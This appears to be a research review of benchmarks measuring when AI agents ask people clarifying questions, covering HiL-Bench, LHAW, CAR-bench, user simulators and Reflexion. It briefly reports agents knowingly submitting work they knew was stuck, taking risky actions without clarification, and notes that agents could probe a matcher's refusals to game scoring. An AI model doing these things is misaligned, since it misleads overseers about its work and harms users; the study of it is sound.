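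Asking every question at the start doesn't work well, because most blockers appear only during the work. In one database, for example, seven columns hold similar ratings, and an agent that hasn't seen them has no reason to ask which one counts as the overall rating. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the ask_human tool but no access to the databases. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since the conflicting statements are often both in the request. The researchers ran this check with only one model and only on database tasks, but a gap of 50 points leaves little doubt that access matters for those tasks.

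### Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores the questions separately from the finished work. Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker. Blocker recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

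Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only 4 of its 50 questions hit a blocker, so its precision is 8%:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} = 0.145$$

An ordinary average of the two figures would be 44%, which would reward the agent for pestering people.

The first results cover four models from early 2026. The pass rates are pass@3, so one success in three runs is enough.

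| Tasks and model | Pass rate, full information | Pass rate, had to ask | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
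| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

(The paper's text gives 38% and 12% for the best model on database and software tasks, but its full list of results agrees with the table.)

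The researchers conclude that these models could do the work but lacked the judgment to ask. That seems right, although the size of the drop also depends on how many blockers each task has. The agent must resolve all of them, so it can resolve most blockers and still fail most tasks. Database tasks have four blockers on average. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in 14% of runs. Given three runs per task, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to the 39.3% it achieved.

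The two GPT models asked only one or two questions per task. More than half of these questions were relevant, but the models missed most of the blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, and many were too broad.

The researchers also report that in 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's "alignment" failures, the agent knew it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. An alignment failure is one in which an agent pursues the wrong aim or knowingly hands in bad work. The 45% is limited evidence because it covers only 20 failures, all from runs in which the agent had no way to ask anyone. When the agent could ask, the share was 40%, also out of 20 failures.

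### Training an agent to ask

The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, by reinforcement learning. For each kind of task, they used 120 tasks for training and held out 30 for testing. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a run, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

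In the announcement of *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that after training, Ask-F1 on the held-out tasks rose by 28 points for databases and 17 for software, and pass rates also rose. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and training on software helped with databases.

This reward strongly favours asking. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end, while a wasted question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%.

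Elfeki and colleagues interpret the transfer between domains as a sign that the model learned to detect uncertainty in general. But every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so the model could instead have learned that there is always something to ask about. Its precision improved along with its recall, which counts against a mere habit of asking more. Settling the question would require including some tasks with nothing missing.

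The April finding that no model recovers more than a fraction of its full-information performance is out of date, because newer models do far better. In early December 2026, HiL-Bench's leaderboard had Muse Wonder at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%, with margins of error of about 4 points, so there was no clear leader. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so something in the set-up has probably changed, and only scores from the same list are comparable.

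Strong general ability doesn't guarantee skill at asking. GPT-6 Astra, which had the top score in two of ShellBench's five harnesses, is only eighth on this leaderboard, at 65.3%. Results also depend on the harness. Scale Labs' *HiL-Dynamics* ran HiL-Bench in commercial coding harnesses and tuned the agent's written instructions. The tuning raised the pass rate from 7% to 53% in Codex, but only from 3% to 15% in Claude Code.

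### When asking is unnecessary

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes details from existing long tasks, and it includes tasks that an agent can finish without help. A language model splits a task's instructions into separate pieces of information about the goal (what to produce), the constraints (rules and thresholds), the inputs (which files or data to use) or the context (such as company jargon). The model then estimates how critical each piece is and how easily an agent could guess it, and deletes one or two pieces.

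Pu and colleagues decide whether a gap matters by running agents on each altered task several times, rather than relying on the model's estimates. If every run fails, the gap is "outcome-critical". If the results vary, it is "divergent", and if every run succeeds, it is "benign". They also remove tasks that have turned into different but complete ones. For instance, "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", which an agent can do without asking anything.

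The final set has 285 tasks from three benchmarks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. An agent that always asks would therefore interrupt someone needlessly on the benign tasks, about a quarter of the set. The table shows results for three models on two of the benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, and SWE-Bench Pro. The pass rates are again pass@3.

| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | Pass rate without asking → with | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | Pass rate without asking → with |
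|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking questions, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. Pu and colleagues say it asks too much. On the software tasks, though, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points by asking often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing, so whether a model asks too much depends on the task.

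Models can also adjust how often they ask when told how busy the person is. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when its instructions described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help. When the instructions described a busy executive instead, it asked 124. Its gain in partial credit fell from 25.6 points to 16.7, so it kept about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions and was therefore somewhat able to pick out the less useful ones to drop.

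*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a test of voice assistants in cars, penalizes needless questions more strictly. The agent has 58 tools and must follow 19 policies. In 50 of the original 240 tasks, the driver's request is ambiguous. (*Policy as Code* (2026) reports that there were 254 public tasks by September 2026.) For example, a driver may ask for a route to Paris when the navigation system offers several. If nothing in the car's data settles the choice, the agent should ask. If the driver's stored preferences include always taking the fastest route, the agent should look them up, and it fails the whole task if it asks. Failing the task is a harsh penalty for one question, though it makes some sense when the person answering is driving.

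The best model in the published results, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 68% of these ambiguous tasks at least once in three runs but only 46% every time. GPT-5 also solved 68% at least once but only 36% every time, so it could solve many tasks that it didn't solve reliably. Kirmayr and colleagues examined the tasks on which GPT-5 did poorly or inconsistently. About 90% of its failures on ambiguous requests came from acting too soon, either by carrying out a best guess or by asking the driver before checking the available data. Mistakes by the simulated driver were the only cause of failure on four of the 50 tasks.

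### Rules that nobody mentioned

An agent that lacks a goal usually gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. A missing constraint is harder to notice because the agent can finish the task without it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *AM-Bench* with 48 tasks. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses and ran each combination three times.

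Compared with the complete versions, unclear goals lowered the share of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context led agents to use an average of 66,600 more tokens, perhaps because they had to compare possible sources. Unclear constraints lowered the share of finished tasks by only 2.1 points but the share of runs that obeyed all the rules by 73.0 points.

Nobody answers the agents' questions in AM-Bench. Huang and colleagues instead estimate what answers would have been worth. Let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked during a run and 0 if it didn't, let $J$ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $F$ be the same system's average success on the complete version of the task. The estimated result with an answer is

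$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

If an agent asked a question during a run, the run is scored as if the agent had received full instructions from the start. Other runs keep their results. On this estimate, answers would help agents complete much of the work they had left unfinished but would not prevent most rule violations, probably because agents seldom ask about rules when they can continue without knowing them.

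In some tasks, Huang and colleagues delete a rule from the instructions and still mark the agent down for breaking it, which is rather harsh. A careful employee might ask before opening a confidential file, but nobody can ask about every rule that might exist. The practical lesson for users is to write down prohibitions first, because an agent is more likely to ask about a missing goal than a missing prohibition.

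Huang and colleagues also found that how often an agent asked varied more between the four harnesses than between the five models. This fits the results from HiL-Dynamics.

### When an answer is most useful

Suppose an agent spends 30 steps building a quarterly report and then learns that its user meant fiscal quarters. The answer would have been worth much more at the second step. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit on the value of an answer. Let $V_d(t)$ be the value of learning a missing detail of type $d$ at time $t$, and let $C_d(t)$ be the share of the actions so far that depended on that detail. Then

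$$V_d(t) \le V_d(0)\,\bigl(1 - C_d(t)\bigr)$$

because the agent can't take those actions back. This is a simplification, since agents can often redo work, but it leads to a useful prediction. The goal affects almost everything an agent does, so an answer about the goal should lose its value quickly. An answer about which file to use should keep its value until the agent needs the file.

To test this, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of LHAW's altered tasks and switched off the agent's ability to ask. In each run, they inserted a message from the user containing the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The table gives pass@3 on two of the three benchmarks.

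| Missing detail | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

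On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a run did almost as well as agents that knew it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. These runs last only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes at the first or second action.

Gulati and colleagues claim more in their summary than their table supports. They state that goal information loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run, and that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Neither claim holds on SWE-Bench Pro, where learning the goal 90% of the way through a run still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. An agent can still rewrite a function late in a coding task, whereas a short chain of tool calls may leave no room for a second try. Each row of the table also uses only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little.

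In HiL-Bench, an agent that asked before looking around missed most of the blockers. That finding is compatible with these results if the agent begins by reading. Opening files and inspecting a database does not commit it to a course of action, so it can look for gaps first, ask about them, and only then start making changes.

Gulati and colleagues also recorded when three models asked questions unprompted, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that all three miss the best time to ask. But these sessions used the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. The timing of an answer made little measurable difference there, and agents solved at most 29% of the tasks even with full instructions. A test of unprompted questions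 on MCP-Atlas, where late answers clearly hurt performance, would give better evidence of whether agents ask too late.

### A price per question or Ask-F1

ProductQA subtracts a fixed price for each consultation, while HiL-Bench reports Ask-F1 next to the pass rate. The two methods reward different behaviour. Suppose a task has $k$ blockers and an agent asks $n$ questions, $h$ of which each resolve a different blocker while the rest are irrelevant. Precision is then $h/n$ and recall is $h/k$, so the formula simplifies to

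$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2h}{n + k}$$

One more question therefore raises the expected Ask-F1 if its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the current Ask-F1. For example, an agent with an Ask-F1 of 60% should ask when that chance is above 30%. This threshold doesn't depend on how much the answer matters or how busy the person is.

If each question carries a penalty, the agent should ask when the answer raises its chance of success by more than the penalty. Under this rule, an agent on HiL-Bench that expects to miss one of four blockers should ask nothing, because resolving only three earns nothing. Ask-F1 would still give an agent credit for resolving three.

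In the published results for software tasks, the two methods rank a pair of agents differently. The last column is the pass rate minus 0.005 per question, so solving one task offsets asking 200 questions.

| Agent, software tasks | Pass rate | Questions per task | Ask-F1 | Score at a price of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.094 | 4.7 | 0.299 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 1.8 | 0.356 | 0.004 |

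GPT-5.4 has the higher Ask-F1 because it wasted fewer of its questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about seven times as many tasks, so it scores higher overall when the penalty per question is small. The order would reverse at a penalty of about 0.028, but both scores would then be negative, and an agent that never asked would beat both. The calculation is rough because the pass rate counts the best of three runs, while the number of questions is probably an average per run. Tripling the number of questions would still leave Claude ahead at a penalty of 0.005.

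Ask-F1 is the more informative score when agents almost never finish the task, as in April 2026, because it shows which half of the problem they are failing at. The best models now pass more than three-quarters of the tasks, so putting a price on the consulted person's time seems more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent. They would have to set that price themselves, since a surgeon's time and a shop assistant's time have different values.

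*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) trains a small controller, ARIA, to decide at certain points in a run whether a cheap language model should consult a stronger, more expensive one. The adviser is therefore a model and not a person. ARIA learns from a reward like ProductQA's score, with a fixed penalty for each consultation. On a set of software repair tasks, the cheap model alone solved 18% and the expensive one 62%. With ARIA, the pair solved 48% at less than half the cost of the expensive model.

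Sowietzki and colleagues also included a control that consulted about as often as ARIA but at random moments. ARIA had a better balance of success and cost, so the timing of its consultations helped, not only their number. Tests that involve people could use the same control. ProductQA has a similar comparison, with an agent that used up all its advice at the start.

### Several agents and one person

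All these scores measure one agent's questions in isolation. In practice, one person may supervise several agents at once, and each question delays the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this situation mathematically.

In the model, each agent has one task and lacks one detail. In each period, it can either search its records for the detail or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working while it waits. In each period, the person is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question. Each unfinished task adds a penalty equal to its weight $w$ per period, so urgent tasks have high weights. Searches, questions and answers also add small penalties.

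Wang and colleagues use a small example to show that the right order of answers can depend on a task that seems irrelevant. In the example, the person is always available, each agent only has its missing detail left to find, and a single search shows whether the records contain it.

| Task | Weight | Chance that the records contain the detail |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

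A search costs 0.01, and a question with its answer costs 0.10. With only A and B, the person answers one agent in the first period while the other searches, so that period costs 4 + 1 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 5.11 whichever agent is answered. If the person answers A, B's search fails 90% of the time, and B then needs another period and an answer, which cost 1.10. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If the person answers B, A's search fails only 25% of the time, but the extra period and answer then cost 4.10, for an expected total of about 6.14, so answering A first is slightly better.

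Adding task C, which only the person can resolve, reverses the better order. The total loss is now 7.65 if the person answers A first and 7.36 if they answer B first. If they start with A, both B and C will probably still be waiting afterwards. If they start with B, the agent will probably find the detail A needs without help, leaving only C. Neither A nor B has changed, so no score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the right order.

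Under the model, having other work to do can also be a reason to ask sooner. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, the person is free half the time and there is a 50% chance that the records contain the detail. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, and it ends up needing the person half the time. An agent that still has one unit of work should ask at once and work while it waits. This raises the chance that the person has to answer to 75% but lowers the total cost. Even so, this agent could score lower on a measure such as LHAW's gain per question.

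Finding the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation. It adds up the cost of each task on its own and then, for each pair of tasks, a charge for sharing the person. If two agents have no work left and can't find their details by searching, the charge is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{\min(w_i, w_j)}{a}$$

which is the cost of making the less urgent task wait. With weights of 4 and 1 and a person who is free half the time, the charge is 2.

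On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method's cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. The method saved an average of 18% to 31% compared with three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. A fairer comparison is with a version that plans each task well but ignores the queue for the person. Compared with that version, the method saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, so the queue matters mainly when one person supervises many agents.

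Wang and colleagues also ran a trial in which GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose suppliers, four tasks at a time. When searches were expensive, taking the queue into account saved an average of 11.2% if the person was rarely available and nothing if the person was always available. The 11.2% average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely between them.

The agents in this model always know which detail they lack and never act on a guess, and the person's answers are always correct. The model therefore leaves out the mistake that HiL-Bench found most often in the GPT models, carrying on without noticing that a detail was missing. In HiL-Bench, the simulated person serves one agent at a time and is never busy, so there is no queue, and an agent can score well without having learned to keep working while it waits for an answer.

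## How benchmarks simulate users and experts

In most of these tests, a program plays the person who answers the agent, mainly because people are expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine chat assistants, either to solve a maths problem or to write a document. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average and cost $5.33 each for maths and $6.50 for documents. A language model could play the same person for 2 to 17 cents. Yao and colleagues checked τ-bench's 115 shop tasks by running each one 40 times. With real customers at SimulatorArena's rates, those 4,600 runs would have taken about 1,500 hours and cost about $25,000.

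People also make runs hard to repeat. Dou and colleagues found 34 cases in which two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 35% of them, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't. If two agents are tested with different people, some of the difference between their scores will therefore be due to chance.

### Answer keys and matchers

The simplest substitute for a person is an answer key, such as the one ProductQA uses as its expert, which is always correct and available. But the agent doesn't have to word a question, so the benchmark tests only when to ask, not what to ask. An answer key also works only if the agent never needs more than one piece of information at a time.

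A matcher can handle several blockers. It compares the agent's free-text question with a fixed store of answers and returns the one that fits. HiL-Bench's ask_human tool works this way, and its only refusal is "irrelevant question". Each entry in its store includes trigger questions, which are different ways an agent might ask about the blocker. The language model that compares them with the agent's question is not updated, so it stays the same for later agents. It can't invent an answer because it only selects from the store.

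To validate the matcher, Elfeki and colleagues had two people label agents' questions as relevant or irrelevant to each blocker, and a third person settled disagreements. The matcher's precision was 97%, so it rarely answered an irrelevant question. Its recall was 91%, so it refused about one relevant question in eleven. Where recall on a task was below 80%, the researchers added trigger questions until it passed 85%. They say they set the higher target for precision because refusing valid questions would undermine the benchmark, but this seems backwards, since recall measures such refusals.

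The refusals matter because an agent has to resolve every blocker. If each good question has a 91% chance of being accepted, an agent that asks one about each of four blockers has a 31% chance of at least one wrong refusal. It can rephrase the question, but the refused attempt lowers its precision, and the reply "irrelevant question" suggests that the detail doesn't matter.

Even a correct refusal can reveal too much, because it shows the agent that the detail isn't on the matcher's list. A colleague asked about an unimportant detail might instead say "whichever you like". An agent could use the refusals to find out which details affect its score. The matcher also can't answer questions about real ambiguities that the annotators overlooked.

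*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user more initiative. A script splits the instructions for each of 101 command-line tasks into slices. The user reveals some slices when the agent asks, volunteers others, and makes planned interventions, such as changing a requirement halfway through. A language model writes the user's messages, but the script fixes their content. Overall pass rates hardly differed from those of agents that had the full instructions from the start. This doesn't show that the agents were good at asking, because the user may volunteer what they fail to ask about.

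### A model that plays the user

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. It writes each message based on the conversation so far and a description of the customer's goal and personal details. It can respond to unforeseen questions, but it can also give away its goal too early, stop acting as the customer or be more patient than a person would be.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real people with language models playing users. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name, a postcode and an order number, the human customer typed only the name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of the human messages had three words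 or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%. Another simulator, UserLM-8b, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated after errors, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Most simulators trained on human conversations sound much more natural but cover less of what the task requires them to say, according to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026).

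*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its reviewers checked 312 simulated replies, asking whether a person with the same knowledge would have answered similarly, and found only four wrong. But a reviewer who judges replies one at a time can miss patterns across them. For example, they may not notice that a simulated customer gives only polite, complete answers, which would be unusual for a real customer even though each answer is plausible on its own.

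### The same tasks with real customers

Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people and kept everything else the same. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each worked through four of 18 shop tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The researchers had run the benchmark five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each level of success, from no successes to five, so the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was 50% by design. Its average with the American participants was 45.2%.

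The averages are close, but the results for individual tasks differ. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had solved three times out of five. The way the researchers selected the tasks probably explains some of this. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times should look easier on any rerun, even with the same simulator.

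The average also hides differences between groups of people, which a benchmark with one simulated customer can't measure. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users to see who had caused each failure. The user caused 62% of the failures in the human conversations and 40% in the simulated ones. Developers who rely on simulated customers may therefore put too little effort into helping an agent cope with confused customers.

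Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran the larger study, with 451 participants in the United States, all 165 τ-bench tasks and three human conversations per task. Their agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models among their 31 simulators, reaching 77.8% in the best case. It did worse with the four models trained to imitate people. The researchers attributed this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions, so a lower agent score doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

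The gap could be larger with real customers, who forget details such as order numbers without being instructed to. The participants were acting out written roles, and the researchers used a language model to filter out conversations in which someone played the role badly.

### Drift-Bench: when the user is mistaken

A τ-bench customer may be vague but usually has a sound request. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on faulty requests. They took tasks that at least two of three models could solve and rewrote the instructions to introduce one of four faults. In each run, a language model with one of five personalities played the user and answered the agent's questions.

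The table shows success on operating-system and database tasks, averaged over six models, with examples from the imaginary headphone shop. With the original instructions, the average was 83%. (It leaves out a seventh model, GPT-5.2, because the paper gives two different sets of scores for it.)

| Fault | Example | Success without questions | Success with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention: the goal is unclear | "Do something about the headphones page" | 47% | 57% |
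| Premise: an assumption is false | "Refund the kettle" on an order with no kettle | 49% | 58% |
| Parameter: a value is missing | "Discount the slow sellers", with no percentage | 40% | 59% |
| Expression: the wording is ambiguous | "Delete the old listing", when there are two | 45% | 60% |

Asking recovered between a quarter and a half of the loss. It helped most with missing values, where one answer fills the gap. But in about 70% of cases where a premise was false or a value was missing, agents took a risky action without first getting clarification.

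On tasks that used outside services through an API, letting agents ask questions lowered their success, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Bao and colleagues found that after agents started asking questions, they broke the strict format the tools required or gave up when a service returned a confusing error.

Drift-Bench gives its simulated user both the faulty request and the true intention, and instructs it to guide the agent towards the true intention. A real user who mistakenly believes their order included a kettle can't do that. They might insist on a refund for it, and the agent would have to persuade them that they were wrong. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how much asking the user helps when a request rests on a false premise.

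### LongCLI-Bench: help from real people

Some kinds of help are hard to store in advance, such as advice to a programmer who is halfway through the wrong solution. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LongCLI-Bench*, used real people for this. The benchmark has 20 programming tasks, which take an expert an average of more than 16 hours each. The researchers compared four kinds of help:

- In self-correction, the agent sees the test results from its last attempt and tries again, for up to three rounds.
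- With a human plan, it starts with the key steps written out, but no code.
- With guidance, it can ask a person for help up to three times. The person explains what to do next but refuses to write code.
- The last setting combines the plan and the guidance.

| Setting | GPT-5.3-Codex: pass rate | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6: pass rate | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
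| Self-correction | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Guidance | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

In Feng, Sun and colleagues' results, self-correction alone more than doubled both pass rates, and pass rates with a human plan were only 1.7 and 3.3 points higher. Yet they describe the gains from self-correction as marginal and those from human help as significantly higher. If each setting had three runs per task, as in the main experiment, the difference is one or two attempts out of 60. The plan had a clearer advantage in speed, since the agents finished in less than half the time, but the times don't seem to include the time spent writing the plan.

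Combining a plan with guidance worked best, scoring 10.0 and 6.7 points above self-correction. Agents with a plan also asked for help slightly less often. The samples are small and come from two models of early 2026, and people would have to repeat all this work to test each new model.

### Is a simplified human enough for ranking agents?

A simulated customer who is too patient raises every agent's score. If it raises them all equally, the agents' ranking stays the same, and the error matters little to benchmark designers who only want to know which agent is better. Neither τ-bench study can test whether the scores rise equally, because each used only one agent with people.

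Research on search engines, which also uses simulated users, offers some evidence that a simulator can imitate people poorly and still rank systems fairly well. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 14 search systems much as human assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, had ranked them, although it placed one system tenth that they had placed third. *SimEval-IR* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between how realistic a simulated searcher is and how well it ranks systems.

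The best evidence for chat assistants comes from *SimulatorArena*, in which Dou and colleagues compared the ratings assistants received from people with their ratings in simulated conversations. With a basic simulator, the rank correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. These rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator had a detailed profile of the person it was imitating. Even then, the simulator would rank roughly one in four or five pairs of assistants in the wrong order.

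Even these figures may overstate how closely the simulator matches people. Each data point is one assistant at one difficulty level or with one document type, so the correlation rises if people and simulators merely agree that assistants do worse on harder problems. In the document task, people rated all but two weak assistants about equally, so a simulator could achieve a high correlation just by rating those two lower.

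The reply fails when the simulator's errors depend on the agent. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models handle a user's emotions, each of two simulators gave its own model a higher score. The simulators' rankings correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70, but some models moved from the middle of the list to the top two places when people judged them. The personalities of Drift-Bench's simulated users also changed the rankings. Among seven agents, Qwen3 came second with the "intuitive" user, who is vague and goes by feeling, and sixth with the "avoidant" user, who is reluctant to give details. The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.43, although most of the agents scored close together with the avoidant user.

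Common checks of a simulator's quality can miss this kind of error. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to approve broken work or to favour one agent. They then tested four existing sets of quality measures on these faults. Three sets detected five or six faults and the fourth detected none. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranks. The researchers designed their own measures in response to these gaps, and those detected all ten faults.

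A simplified simulation of a human therefore seems good enough to separate a strong agent from a weak one, but not to rank the leading models, which are often only a few points apart. Changing only the simulator can move a score by more than that. With the same agent, Seshadri and colleagues got a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In *GAUGE* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet with GPT-5.4 as the simulated customer lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.21.

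### What to report about the simulated person

A benchmark's report should at least give the name, version and instructions of the model that simulates the person, and state what information that model has, especially whether it has the correct answer. Readers also need to know how often a matcher refuses fair questions or, for a free simulation, what share of failures the simulated user caused. Results with a second simulator from another company would show whether the first gives an advantage to agents built on related models.

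Results from simulators still need to be checked with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. That set can't be very small, because researchers would need about 375 human conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two agents that succeed about 60% of the time. At SimulatorArena's rate for maths, this would cost about $2,000 per agent, which is affordable for the top few models on a leaderboard but not for every new release.

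## Testing whether reflection and feedback help

Suppose the headphone shop's agent tells a customer that a pair of headphones fits a travel case, and the customer replies that it doesn't. The agent can look for its mistake and send a better answer. It can also write a note for later customers, for instance that the catalogue lists the headphones' unfolded size. Researchers call both of these reflection, but a test of the correction should check whether the agent now gets the same task right, while a test of the note should check whether it does better on other tasks.

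*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, reserves "reflection" for reviewing a single attempt and uses "experience" for rules drawn from many attempts. ProductQA's agent falls between the two, because it writes each lesson after one session and uses it in others.

### Reflexion: correcting the same task

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) made retrying a failed task with self-written feedback a standard method for language agents. After a failed attempt, the model reads the record of what it did and writes a short explanation of what went wrong. The harness then resets the task, and the agent tries again with up to three of these explanations in its context.

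The agent needs a signal that it has failed. In ALFWorld's household tasks, one version used a simple rule that counted an attempt as failed if it took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action with the same result. On questions from HotPotQA, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and reported to the agent whether it was right. An agent answering a real user's question would not have this second kind of feedback, because the user would not already have the correct answer.

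The agent, based on GPT-3, completed 130 of the 134 household tasks over 12 rounds of retries. Shinn and colleagues also ran a version that restarted the task without reflecting, and it stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On HotPotQA, the agent scored 8 points higher with written reflections than when it was shown its last failed attempt. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) made a similar comparison in the games Minesweeper and Sokoban. Replacing the agent's reflections with the raw record of its abandoned moves lowered success within three tries and had a smaller effect on the first try.

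### What else changes when an agent reflects

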